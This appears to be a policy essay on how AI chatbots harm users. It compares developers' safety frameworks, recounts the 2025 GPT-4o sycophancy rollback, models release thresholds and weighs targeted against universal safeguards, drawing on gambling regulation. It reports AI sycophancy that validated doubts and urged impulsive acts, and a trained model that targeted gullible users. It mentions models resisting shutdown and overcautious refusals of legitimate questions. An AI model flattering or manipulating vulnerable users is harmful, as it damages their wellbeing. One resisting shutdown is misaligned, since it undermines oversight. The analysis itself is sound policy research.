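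A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous abilities in a new model call for extra protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to harm on that scale: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. If a model crosses the "High" threshold for any of them, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

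Chatbot harms could conceivably reach those numbers. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, that would be 1,200 people. But OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm is also new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Neither suicide nor emotional reliance seems likely to qualify, however many people are affected. Suicide can't be remedied, but it isn't new. Emotional reliance builds up slowly, and people can recover from it.

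An earlier version of the framework also covered persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria, and said that many of the problems with persuasion needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

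OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe, has a lower threshold. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes over a year, few people would call that a single incident. The framework covers manipulation, but mainly influence campaigns and election interference. OpenAI thinks it can deal with many of these risks better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand, so it has set no level of manipulation that would stop or delay a release.

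Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms that AI might cause, such as threats to human existence, but does not specify a number of deaths. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

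Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to covering harm to users, because one of its "critical capability levels" is for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A model that flatters its users because they enjoy it would not obviously count, since nobody is misusing it.

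Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and describes an experiment to test for the ability. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model without explicit instructions, or a comparison group without AI. They then measure attitudes again and observe what people do. A developer could use the same design to test whether an ordinary chatbot changes its users' behaviour without being told to manipulate them.

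| Framework | Harm it aims to prevent | Threshold for manipulation | Threshold for self-harm or emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | None yet | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Threats to human existence or global stability | None | None |
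| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Severe risks from specific dangerous abilities | Exploratory, for misuse | None |

These frameworks are narrow for a good reason. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and nobody can reverse a pandemic the way a company can withdraw a chatbot update. But a narrow framework leaves harms that add up across separate users to the company's other checks, which failed at OpenAI in April 2025.

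### The GPT-4o update

Ten days after removing the persuasion category, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that, besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The *Preparedness Framework* did not apply, because it covers small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability, and this one mostly changed the chatbot's personality.

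OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

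The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers had no specific instruction to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of its good quantitative results despite these testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

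The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and users' reactions had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's written instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the release had seriously harmed one in a million of them, up to 500 people would have been harmed.

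A larger A/B test would not have prevented OpenAI's mistake. Cheng and colleagues later found that people rate sycophantic replies more highly, so adding participants would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the update. The testers had better evidence, even though they couldn't quantify it.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between personalities. In the second, it said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, try some models on volunteers first, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. Most importantly, it said hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results were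 good.

That would make OpenAI's handling of chatbot behaviour more like its handling of catastrophic risks. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it couldn't rule that out. In April 2025, by contrast, the testers would have had to show that something was wrong.

The quick rollback is an argument for releasing a model and monitoring it, since a developer can undo a bad update within days. But it worked because the flattery was obvious enough for users to notice over a weekend. If the update had instead made people slightly lonelier after a month, two days of monitoring would not have detected the effect.

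### Routine tests without a pass mark

When OpenAI wrote its second account, the tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also checked how models answered questions about suicide and health. It used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard tests for future models, but it gave no pass mark for either.

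Later results suggest that a clear fall in scores doesn't necessarily stop a release. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all four of the tests compared earlier, and its share of safe replies on mental health fell to 82%, but OpenAI still released it. OpenAI may have had good reasons, because the tests use unusually hard conversations and protections outside the model may have made up for some of the difference. It may also have run some of these tests only after the release. But outsiders can't tell whether 82% was comfortably acceptable or only just good enough.

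A developer under pressure could pass a challenge test by choosing easier cases. Writing down the rule before seeing the results would still be useful. When OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts in April 2025, it already had favourable numbers and a finished product.

### Four kinds of threshold

A release rule could limit the rate of harm, limit the expected number of cases, require the new model to be no worse than the last, or set a separate limit for the group that fares worst. The same model can pass some of these rules and fail others.

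In an invented example, 1% of a chatbot's users are high-risk. The new model seriously harms 50 in every 100,000 of them a year, and 0.5 in every 100,000 of the other users. The old model harmed 20 in every 100,000 high-risk users and 1 in every 100,000 of the others. These rates include only harm that would not have happened without the chatbot.

| Cases a year | Old model, 10 million users | New model, 10 million users | Old model, 1 billion users | New model, 1 billion users |
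|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk users | 20 | 50 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Other users | 99 | 50 | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| Total | 119 | 100 | 11,900 | 9,950 |

The new model harms about 1 in 100,000 users a year overall. That is about 100 people if the product has 10 million users, and about 10,000 if it has a billion. A limit of 2 in 100,000 would allow both, because a fixed rate permits more cases as the number of users grows.

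| Threshold | 10 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 cases per 100,000 users a year | Release | Release |
| At most 1,000 expected cases a year | Release | Stop |
| No more cases overall than with the old model | Release | Release |
| At most 30 cases per 100,000 in any known group | Stop | Stop |

A maximum rate is the easiest rule to test, but the developer has to choose what to count. Suppose an old model fails in 1 in 10,000 messages and its users send 100 messages a week each, so the average user gets one bad reply every 100 weeks. A new model fails in only 0.8 in 10,000 messages, but people enjoy it more and send 150 a week. The average user now gets a fifth more bad replies, even though the rate per message has fallen by a fifth. A limit on the rate per message would favor the new model and reward the developer for making a chatbot that people use more.

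A limit on expected cases takes account of scale, but nobody can check it directly before release. To stay under 1,000 cases with a billion users, the model in the example would have to harm fewer than one user in a million. Confirming this would mean following about three million users for a year without finding a case, by the rule of three. The limit also requires a lower rate of harm from companies with more users, for no obvious reason. If 100 companies with 10 million users each released the same model, it would still harm about 10,000 people a year, but each company would be well under its limit.

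Requiring a new model to be no worse than the last one avoids the question of how much harm is acceptable, but it accepts whatever harm the last model did. It also allows a slow decline if each comparison has a margin of error. If ten models in a row each cause 5% more harm than the one before, and the tests can't detect so small a change, the tenth will cause 63% more harm than the model the company started with. Comparing every new model with the same older one would reduce this problem.

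In the example, the "no worse" rule also allows a model that more than doubles the risk to high-risk users, because ordinary users' risk has halved and there are 99 times as many of them. Only the separate limit for each group would block this model. The main weakness of separate limits is that they protect only groups the developer has thought of and can measure. A developer that checks 100 small groups will also see some appear to do badly by chance, so it needs to confirm a bad result with fresh data before delaying a release.

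### Benefits grow with users too

One objection to counting cases is that a product with more users also helps more people. Suppose the model in the example prevents three serious harms, perhaps by persuading people to see a doctor, for every one it causes. With 10 million users, it prevents 300 a year and causes 100. With a billion, it prevents 30,000 and causes 10,000. If the smaller product is worth having, so is the larger one, but a limit of 1,000 cases would block the larger one and result in 20,000 more serious harms a year.

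That is a strong argument against a fixed limit on the number of cases, at least where the developer has real evidence of the benefits, but a much weaker argument against reducing the harm. If a $10 million improvement would halve the risk for everyone, a company with 10 million users would pay about $200,000 for each case prevented, and one with a billion users would pay about $2,000. The larger company should therefore do far more testing and repair, even if both products have the same balance of benefit and harm.

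Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar point about AI as a whole in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build it. Applied to a chatbot, this means that a developer should ask which harms it could remove before release and how long that would take, as well as whether the benefits exceed the harms.

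Delaying a release can also harm people, because they keep using the old model. In the example with a billion users, suppose a month's extra work would bring high-risk users' risk back down to its old level. If the developer releases the new model now and repairs it later, about 829 people will be seriously harmed during that month. If it waits, about 992 will be. Waiting prevents 250 cases among high-risk users but adds 413 among the rest, a net increase of 163. The developer should wait only if a case among high-risk users is more than 1.65 times as bad as a case among the rest, or if it gives extra weight to people who are already badly off.

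Different numbers would favour waiting. If the new model made no difference to ordinary users, a month's delay would spare 250 high-risk users and harm nobody, and the developer would need a very good reason to go ahead. This is roughly the position with an update that only makes a chatbot more likeable. A delay is also easier to justify when the harm is irreversible or slow to appear, since monitoring then can't rescue the people it affects first. (A developer may also be able to release the model to everyone except the high-risk group, if it can find them.)

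A company that delays a release may also lose users to a competitor with a worse chatbot. Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them, but only if the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. OpenAI must also admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

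This reasoning is less persuasive for a chatbot's manner than for the race to build the most capable AI, because a developer that spends a month correcting how its model talks to people with delusions can keep selling its existing model and continue its research. Developers do sometimes accept delay and expense, though in the examples below the concern was the dangers of very capable models. Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. OpenAI has accepted a computing overhead of about 20% for its new monitoring, according to Constantin.

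### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, harm to a small group can keep a product off the market. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has no minimum number of victims, and it applies even if the distortion is an effect of the system and not its purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

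How far this protects chatbot users depends on what counts as exploiting a vulnerability. A chatbot that clumsily agrees with a person who has psychosis may not be exploiting the illness. The case would be clearer if a chatbot had learned in training to encourage bad decisions only in users with a disability, much as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out gullible users. The Act's list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness or gullibility. The Act also bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, and that ban protects everyone, but both bans require significant harm, so neither is likely to cover flattery that harms each person only slightly.

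The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must decide, before releasing their most advanced models, whether the models' "systemic" risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must add protections or hold the model back. Companies must always assess the four risks that appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

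The code also mentions public mental health as an example of other risks companies should consider, and the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach. A company could therefore treat a small rise in delusions across a billion users as a systemic risk and set a threshold for it. OpenAI's framework, its public summary of how it follows the code, lists only the four compulsory risks. But it says OpenAI will update a model's safety report if changes in the model's use materially increase the risk, so growth from 10 million to a billion users could in principle lead to a new assessment.

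California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. A separate state law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts some products, such as bots used only for customer service.

Under SB 243, as passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish the details. If the company knows a user is a child, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for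 actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

This is a condition for release, but it is easy to meet because the law requires a protocol without limiting how often it may fail. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Referrals will probably rise in proportion to the number of users, so these figures won't show which chatbot is safer unless companies also disclose how many people used each chatbot and how many users in crisis got no referral.

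## Should safeguards target high-risk users or change the product for everyone?

ChatGPT has both safeguards for high-risk users and safeguards that apply to everyone, and OpenAI has published far more about how they work than about whether they help. The evidence from gambling is better, and it favours compulsory changes to the product over opt-in tools. But some universal measures have failed, and none removes the need to help people already in trouble.

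### Targeted safeguards in chatbots

A targeted safeguard starts by detecting which users may be at risk. OpenAI's systems look for signs of distress, and since 2025 ChatGPT has passed some sensitive conversations to a safer model. It also shows the number of a local crisis line, a kind of referral that California's SB 243 now requires. OpenAI estimated that poor replies about suicide fell by 65%, but that figure covers the retrained model and the added safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the rerouting contributed. It also measures what the chatbot wrote, not whether more people called a crisis line.

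OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adults. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, ideally within an hour, and decides whether to send the alert. The contact learns that self-harm came up but doesn't see the conversation. OpenAI based the feature on expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. That guidance is a good reason to try the alerts but isn't evidence that they work, and people with nobody to nominate can't use them.

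OpenAI gives teenagers stronger protections. In January 2026, it began estimating which accounts belong to people under 18, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Those users now get a separate version of the chatbot, which OpenAI announced in August in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version reminds them to take breaks, and OpenAI's rules forbid it to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can set "quiet hours" and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI tests the model's replies against standards for teenagers, but the announcement includes no results on teenagers' wellbeing.

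Age prediction also makes mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would leave about 12 million without the extra protections. If ChatGPT has 800 million adult users, every 1% misclassified as teenagers would put 8 million adults in the teen version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that they can leave it by proving their age.

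### Universal safeguards in chatbots

Training a model to flatter less changes the product for everyone, so the developer doesn't need to know who is at risk. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT in 2025 partly to encourage real-world relationships and to stop it from affirming delusions. The new model gave far fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's own guidelines. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to apologise after a critical reply than after a flattering one, which is the best evidence that such a change would affect people. But a retrained chatbot would be much less critical than the critical one in those experiments, so its effect would probably be smaller.

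Written instructions are an easier way to change every conversation. Fable 5.1 did much better in simulated conversations about suicide with claude.ai's system prompt than without it, though that doesn't measure how much real users benefit.

ChatGPT also suggests a break during long sessions, but users can ignore the suggestion. Gambling companies in Norway have to impose breaks. Rossow and colleagues report that in 2019 players had to stop for ten minutes in every hour on Multix, a gambling terminal found in kiosks and pubs, and for 90 seconds in every hour at the state monopoly's online casino. Ninety seconds is long enough to notice the time but probably too short to do something else. OpenAI's announcements include no figures on whether its optional reminders shorten sessions.

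A developer can also change the defaults. It could give every adult the less intimate persona that teenagers get, or leave the chatbot's memory off until a user turns it on. Memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, which is an argument for leaving it off, but information from earlier conversations can also help a model detect that a user is in danger. Leaving memory off by default could therefore weaken some targeted safeguards.

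### What happened when Norway changed its slot machines

On 1 July 2006, Norway banned slot machines from accepting banknotes, so players had to use coins. *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines* (Hansen and Rossow, 2010) compared surveys of about 20,000 teenagers in each of three years, two before the ban and one after it. Gambling hardly changed between the first two surveys. After the ban, teenagers played slot machines 20% less often, the share who played frequently fell by 26%, and the share with gambling problems fell by 20%.

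Tidsskrift for Norsk psykologforening's *Forbud mot spill gir Samfunnsgevinst* (2012), a summary of Hansen's doctoral thesis on Norway's slot-machine reforms, reports that light, moderate and heavy players all gambled less, and that the heaviest players changed most. The review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that the proportion of teenagers who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much after the banknote ban as the proportion who gambled at least 20 times. A measure applied to everyone therefore seems to have most helped the people a targeted measure would have tried to identify. This fits what Kesaite and colleagues call the total consumption model, in which heavy use and harm fall when a population's average use falls.

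The study had no comparison group outside Norway, so something else that happened in 2006 could explain part of the change. Similar measures have failed elsewhere. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an Australian trial with 779 gamblers in which limiting machines to notes of $20 or less had no effect on gambling, perhaps because players could still put money in quickly. According to the review of product design, revenue rose in South Australia after the state restricted the number of machines in each venue.

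In 2007 Norway removed all its slot machines, and later replaced them with a much smaller number of terminals that limited losses. Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, used national surveys to measure gambling before and after the change. On average, 18.7% of Norwegians had played slot machines in the past year in 2005–2007, and 1.5% had played them or the new terminals in 2008–2013. Use of foreign gambling sites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%, so few people seem to have moved there. But most people the pollsters called didn't take part, and heavy gamblers may have been the least willing to answer. Science Norway reports that people who sought treatment after the ban were younger than earlier patients and gambled more online, which the ban didn't cover.

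### Limits on losses and stakes

Norsk Tipping, Norway's state monopoly, introduced a monthly loss cap of 20,000 kroner in 2016 and later lowered it for young adults. Gaming Intelligence reports the newer caps as 3,000 kroner for players aged 20 and 21 and 5,000 for those aged 22 to 24. Players must also set their own limit below the cap, and Norsk Tipping has put the average of these limits at 3,600 kroner.

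A loss cap applies to everyone but affects only people who lose a lot. Norsk Tipping set a monthly cap of 2,000 kroner for customers under 20. Only about 2,000 of its roughly 30,000 customers that age had lost more than that in at least one month of the previous year, according to Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit for customers*. The company didn't have to predict who was at risk, and more than nine in ten of these customers would have noticed no difference. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be a limit on hours of use, but hours are a much poorer guide to harm than money lost.

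Lotteritilsynet, the Norwegian regulator, thinks the lower caps for young people work well. In *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), it credits them with part of a fall in average losses at Norsk Tipping's online casino. But the casino gained nearly 50,000 customers in a year, and the average would also fall if the new customers bet less than everyone else. The number of Norsk Tipping customers who lost more than 10,000 kroner a month stayed at just over 5,100.

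First-time calls to Norway's gambling helpline rose by 44% in 2025, almost entirely because of online casinos. Of 422 calls about online casinos, 273 concerned only foreign sites, 15 concerned only Norsk Tipping and 110 concerned both. This could mean that the caps protect Norsk Tipping's customers, or that they drive people in trouble to sites without caps. Some evidence suggests that people aren't moving to those sites in large numbers. Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling* reports that 2.6% of Norwegian gamblers used unlicensed foreign companies in 2025, down from 3.8% the year before. Very few of the 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers in a survey cited by *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* had played elsewhere after reaching their limit, but those few may be the people in most danger.

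Heavy gamblers also use exceptions to loss limits. Norsk Rikstoto, which runs betting on horses, lets customers add a year's winnings to their loss limit, and 97% of its high-risk customers have turned this option on. Software faults can also weaken safeguards. Lotteritilsynet fined Norsk Rikstoto after 806 customers were able to exceed their limits, and fined Norsk Tipping because, for four months, people who used its app on an iPhone or iPad couldn't ban themselves from gambling. Chatbot developers should likewise test each safeguard in the finished product, as well as the model.

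Britain combines a universal limit with targeted checks. Since spring 2025, online slot machines have had a maximum stake of £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25, according to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*. DCMS's *Government response to consultation on proposals for the introduction of a maximum* says the limits should work alongside checks on whether heavy spenders are in financial difficulty. The evidence for the limits was thin when ministers chose them. *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2024), by the Regulatory Policy Committee, a government watchdog, noted that the research did not establish a causal link between stake limits and harmful gambling.

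Early results are mixed. AlienWP's *UK online gambling yield rises 7% to £1.55 billion in Q1 2026* reports that revenue from slots was 12% higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier, before the limits began. Sessions longer than an hour fell by 12%, but the total number of sessions rose by 18%, so some people may have split their play into shorter visits. None of these figures measures harm. *Gambling Commission provides post-Pilot update on financial risk assessments* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the regulator finished a pilot of the assessments and published an update in April. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings from an official evaluation of the stake limits and its financial vulnerability checks by the end of 2026, so it is too early to say which has done more.

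### Tools that people have to choose

Few people use voluntary tools. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviewed 55 studies of spending limits, self-exclusion, feedback and similar measures. In one study of almost 50,000 gamblers, only 1.31% had set a deposit limit. In another, researchers sent about 25,000 people messages encouraging them to set one. Of those who got the message, 0.71% set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who didn't. Riley and colleagues think uptake is low partly because gamblers see the tools as meant for people who already have a problem.

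The same could happen with Trusted Contact. About 1.35 million ChatGPT users may show signs of suicidal planning each week. If 1.31% of them had nominated a contact, OpenAI could send alerts for only about 18,000 of them.

Heavy gamblers who set a limit cut their spending more than those who didn't, but they may have been the ones who already wanted to stop. One study avoided this problem by comparing people who were prompted to set limits with people who were not. The prompts led to more limits but did not reduce gambling. Self-exclusion, in which gamblers ban themselves, has better results on average, but about a third of the people in one multi-venue scheme broke the ban.

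Design can lead more people to use a voluntary tool. After Norsk Tipping made its exclusion button easier to see in November 2025, the number of people banning themselves from all its games rose by 200%. The Netherlands went further and changed the default. Since October 2024, online gamblers there have had a monthly limit of €350, or €150 if they are under 24. They can ask for a higher limit, but the company must then warn them of the dangers. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling regulator reports positive results from player loss limits* says that high losses have become less common without a significant move to illegal sites. A chatbot developer could similarly make a less flattering persona the default and explain the risks to anyone who wants to change it.

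*The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues, 2024) concludes from the international evidence that universal measures work best when governments apply them consistently. These measures include compulsory limits and controls on the most harmful features of games. The Commission also considers targeted help essential, but it criticises governments for neglecting universal measures.

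### Does better prediction weaken Rose's case?

Rose favoured the population strategy partly because doctors were bad at predicting who would fall ill. Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Rose*, argue that doctors have since become good enough at predicting heart disease to reopen the question. Rose compared changing one risk factor, such as cholesterol, slightly across a whole population with treating people in whom it was high. Doctors now combine age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors into one estimate of risk. They also recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, for almost everyone who already has heart disease, because these patients are in danger whatever their cholesterol level. A high-risk strategy that identifies the people in most danger can prevent more deaths than the single-factor version Rose examined.

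The decline in heart disease deaths supports both strategies. Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022), in *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, combined 22 studies covering 500 million people to explain the decline in rich countries since 1970. They attributed 48% of it to lower risk factors in the population and 42% to medical care. Estimates from individual studies ranged from 19% to 73% for risk factors and from 25% to 56% for medical care, so the difference between the two averages means little.

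Chatbot developers may get better at predicting which users are in danger, since they can combine signs from many conversations. If they do, they can protect those users without changing the product for everyone else. A novelist could still write a frank scene about suicide, and someone who likes a warm, chatty assistant could keep it. Developers can also justify stronger measures for a few people than for everyone.

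But AI developers rarely find out what happened to a user, whereas heart doctors can follow thousands of patients for ten years and see which predictions were right. Without knowing the outcomes, a developer can train a classifier to recognise what experts consider worrying, but can't check whether the people flagged were the ones who came to harm.

### The case against singling people out

Most flags may be false, since at a prevalence of one in 1,000, about half the flags from even the accurate classifier described earlier were wrong. People also resent being wrongly flagged. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were annoyed that ChatGPT had mistaken them for teenagers and that they might have to submit an official ID or a selfie video to correct it. Someone who feels watched can open a new account, switch to another chatbot or learn which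 words to avoid. Avoiding words is the most worrying response, because the person keeps using the product but no longer says how they feel.

A targeted safeguard may apply to few people, but it requires monitoring everyone. OpenAI's systems have to scan all conversations to find the ones that mention suicide. Trusted Contact also uses human reviewers, which makes the alerts more reliable but further reduces users' privacy.

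Detection also misses people who aren't at high risk yet. *Gambling and public health* (Wardle, Reith and colleagues, 2019) cites a British study of regular betting-shop customers who were below the level of problem gambling, about one in three of whom scored worse a year later. In an Australian study, half of all problem gamblers were new cases. These findings are a strong argument for prevention before anyone shows signs of trouble. However, a worse score may mean only one more symptom, and other people's scores will have improved. Chatbot users may change faster, if Morrin is right that some drift into delusions over days or weeks.

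The 2019 paper also argues that if gambling harm is treated as the problem of a few "problem gamblers", regulators will pay for treatment and urge self-control, and companies can keep their most profitable games. The gambling industry supports this approach, and the Lancet commission also thinks it draws attention away from how companies behave. AI developers have a similar incentive, because providing a crisis-line number costs them almost nothing, while making replies less flattering may lose them users, who tend to prefer flattery.

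However, an idea can suit an industry and still be true. If most serious harm from chatbots does fall on a small group, protecting that group is the right policy even though developers like it. OpenAI has also changed its main model, which it would have had less reason to do if it blamed only vulnerable users. Because developers have a conflict of interest, independent researchers should measure where the harm falls.

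### The case against changing the product for everyone

A universal safeguard reaches people whom no classifier would find, including those who never mention their troubles, but everyone has to accept its drawbacks. A model trained to be careful about mental health may answer a nurse's question about overdoses with a crisis-line number, or respond to ordinary sadness by suggesting a therapist. A developer might also make a companion chatbot less warm, which is a loss for lonely people who get real comfort from it. Average results could hide that loss.

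Universal measures may also help better-off people most. In 2008, Frohlich and Potvin raised this objection to Rose's population strategy. People with more money, education and time find it easier to act on health advice, so a campaign can improve the average while widening the gap between rich and poor. McLaren and colleagues replied in 2010 that the danger is greatest when a measure relies on each person to change their own behaviour, and much smaller when it changes the conditions in which everyone lives. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* gives examples of the second kind, such as Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats and Finland's halving of the salt in processed food, which people can benefit from without following any health advice.

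By that reasoning, training a chatbot to flatter less should not widen inequality much, but a guide to using AI wisely or a hard-to-find setting might. Targeted safeguards can widen it too, since parental alerts help teenagers whose parents have the time and knowledge to link an account.

Even a compulsory measure can suit some people better than others. *One size does not fit all* points out that a single limit on gambling losses may be too high to protect people on low incomes and needlessly strict for the rich, so it proposes limits based on income. But companies would then have to find out what their customers earn, which would again intrude on their privacy.

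### How accurate must detection be?

The imaginary chatbot from earlier has a million users. Its 10,000 high-risk users suffer 2,000 cases of serious harm a year, and if everyone else has a 0.1% chance of such harm, they suffer another 990. The developer can afford only one of two safeguards. The targeted one halves the risk for anyone a classifier flags, and the universal one cuts everyone's risk by a fifth.

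The universal safeguard prevents 598 cases. The targeted one prevents 1,000 if the classifier finds every high-risk user, and proportionally fewer if it misses some. Leaving aside the few cases it prevents among people flagged by mistake, it does better when the classifier's recall, the share of high-risk users it finds, is above

universal cut in risk ÷ (targeted cut in risk × high-risk users' share of cases) = 0.20 ÷ (0.50 × 0.67) ≈ 60%

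If ordinary users had a 1% risk instead, high-risk users would account for only 17% of cases. The formula would give about 240%, so even a perfect classifier could not match the universal safeguard. The developer therefore needs to know how the harm is spread across users before it spends money on better detection.

The calculation so far leaves out the inconvenience to users. Suppose the victim in each case loses 100 days of healthy life, and blander answers are as bad for each user as losing a hundredth of a day (about 14 minutes) a year. The universal safeguard then saves 59,800 days and loses 10,000, a net gain of 49,800. Suppose also that being flagged is as bad as losing half a day, because of overcautious replies and identity checks. The table shows how good the classifier must be for the targeted safeguard to match that gain.

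| Ordinary users flagged by mistake | Number of people | Recall needed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 57% | 37% |
| 5% | 49,500 | 76% | 13% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 99% | 9% |

In the first row, the targeted safeguard can be the better choice even though nearly two thirds of its flags are wrong, because the harm it prevents among the roughly 5,700 people it flags correctly outweighs the trouble it causes the other 9,900. By the last row, false flags cancel almost all of that advantage. A developer can therefore tolerate many false flags if they only display a phone number, but very few if they lock people out or alert their relatives.

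The value of the universal safeguard is just as sensitive to the small harm it does each user. If blander answers were as bad for each user as losing an hour and a half a year, the total harm would exceed the benefit, and the developer would do better to leave the product unchanged.

If some high-risk users evade a targeted safeguard, the classifier has to find more of them. For example, if a third of the users it finds get around the safeguard, as a third of gamblers did in the self-exclusion scheme, it must find 90% of high-risk users instead of 60% to prevent as many cases as the universal safeguard.

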